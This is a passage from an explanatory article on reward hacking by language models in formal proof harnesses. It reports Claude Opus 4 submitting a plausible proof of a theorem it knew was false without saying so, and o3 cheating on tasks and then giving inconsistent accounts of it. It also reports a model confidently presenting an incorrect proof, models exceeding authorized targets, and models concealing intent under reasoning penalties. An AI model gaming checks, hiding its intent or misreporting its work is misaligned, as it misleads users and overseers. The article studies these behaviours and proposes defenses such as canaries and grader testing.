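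The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, and Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a training set would have lasting effects. The results apply more directly to provers that can read earlier accepted proofs while they work. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

None of the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, Vaid, or Lyu and colleagues used a proof checker. These experiments show how cheating can grow once a harness accepts it, but not how often a harness built around Lean or Dafny accepts cheating. The closest case with a proof checker is Meituan's prover, where most of the accepted proofs failed a stricter check.

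### Did the models know?

A trick can spread without any intention, but a model may still recognize that it is not doing what the user wants. Anthropic described a relevant case in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), a report on the models' abilities and safety. During training, Anthropic had accidentally asked Claude Opus 4 to prove a false theorem in Lean, that all real numbers x, y and z satisfy

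6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²))).

The model found a counterexample. If all three numbers are −1, the left side is 18. The factors on the right are −3 and −3 + √9 = 0, so their product is 0.

The task had probably lost a hypothesis, since the inequality is true when the sum s = x + y + z is not negative. The square root is then at least s, so the right side is at least 2s². Since s² is always at least 3(xy + yz + zx), the right side is at least 6(xy + yz + zx).

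In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4 considered giving the user the counterexample. It also considered using `sorry`, with a comment that the theorem appeared to be false, but thought the user might not want comments. It instead submitted a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem.

This was dishonest, but Anthropic does not report that Lean accepted the attempt, so it was not a false success like those in DeepSeek's proofs. Taucher (2025) brought the episode to the Lean forum in *System card*. The model had reasoned that Lean could not prove a false theorem. GasStationManager asked people to imagine a later model that reached the same point and knew how to fool the checker.

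A few weeks later, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reported that models cheated on programming and AI research tasks but disavowed cheating when asked about it. After OpenAI's o3 had planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. A model's later answer also does not establish what influenced it when it chose the shortcut.

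Both reports concern models from 2025. The 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar episode, though it does not mention Lean. The model was asked to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved. It identified the problem as underspecified and first made a real attempt. It then settled on the trivial case where the free variables are zero, tried 56 versions of this approach and confidently presented an incorrect proof.

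Anthropic also measured a pattern of internal activity that it associates with desperation. This activity rose as the attempts failed and dropped when the model chose the trivial case. The episode fits the evidence from Verus that models cheat mostly when they cannot find a proof, though one episode can't establish a cause.

Newer models seem to cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarizes the same card, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals. In a different test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the newer model did so 0% of the time. Neither test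 involved formal proofs.

The evidence suggests that models can often tell when an answer is not what the user wanted and sometimes submit it anyway. It gives little reason to think they were pursuing a separate goal.

### Checking the proof instead of the reasoning

Penalties might teach a model to hide its cheating. According to Vaid, *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) found that models penalized for their reasoning kept cheating but concealed their intent.

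A harness can audit a submitted proof without relying on the model's reasoning. Lean's kernel checks the same proof term, and the proof depends on the same axioms, whether that reasoning is honest, misleading or missing. This is an advantage over tasks where the main way to detect cheating is to read the model's explanation.

The audit can still miss a trick, and training then reinforces it even if the model conceals nothing. Suppose developers block the trick from the earlier example, but another appears in 0.01% of outputs and always passes. Under the same assumptions, it would make up half of all outputs after four rounds instead of two. Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a fixed rule in four of their runs, and the model exploited a different one. The model that Ma and colleagues trained also tried rewording a forbidden assumption.

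Language models could help find these gaps by reading accepted proofs. GasStationManager gave o3 and Claude Opus 4 the false `apply?` proof from DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions. Neither model had access to Lean, but both identified the `apply?` line as a problem. They also both rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors, so their objections are a reason to examine a proof more closely, not to reject it.

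GasStationManager also suggested adding *canaries*, statements that the developers know are false, to the training set. If the harness accepts a proof of one, it has a flaw, even if nobody has thought of the exploit that the proof used. The false inequality that Anthropic posed by accident would have made a good canary. Jason Rute doubted that language models would always try to prove an obviously false statement, so canaries need to look plausible. Claude Opus 4 did try to prove a false statement, even after it had found a counterexample.

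Developers who discard every model caught by a canary may end up selecting models that avoid canaries but still cheat elsewhere. It would be better to use the canary to find and repair the fault in the harness, which is also METR's general advice for reward hacking. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for faults before training begins, by testing the grader with generated wrong answers.

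If developers find a fault in the harness after training has started, fixing it may not be enough. Meituan's prover still sometimes cheated after its developers resumed training with a stricter check. Developers should also recheck the proofs they have already collected, remove the false ones and restart from a version of the model that was not trained on them.
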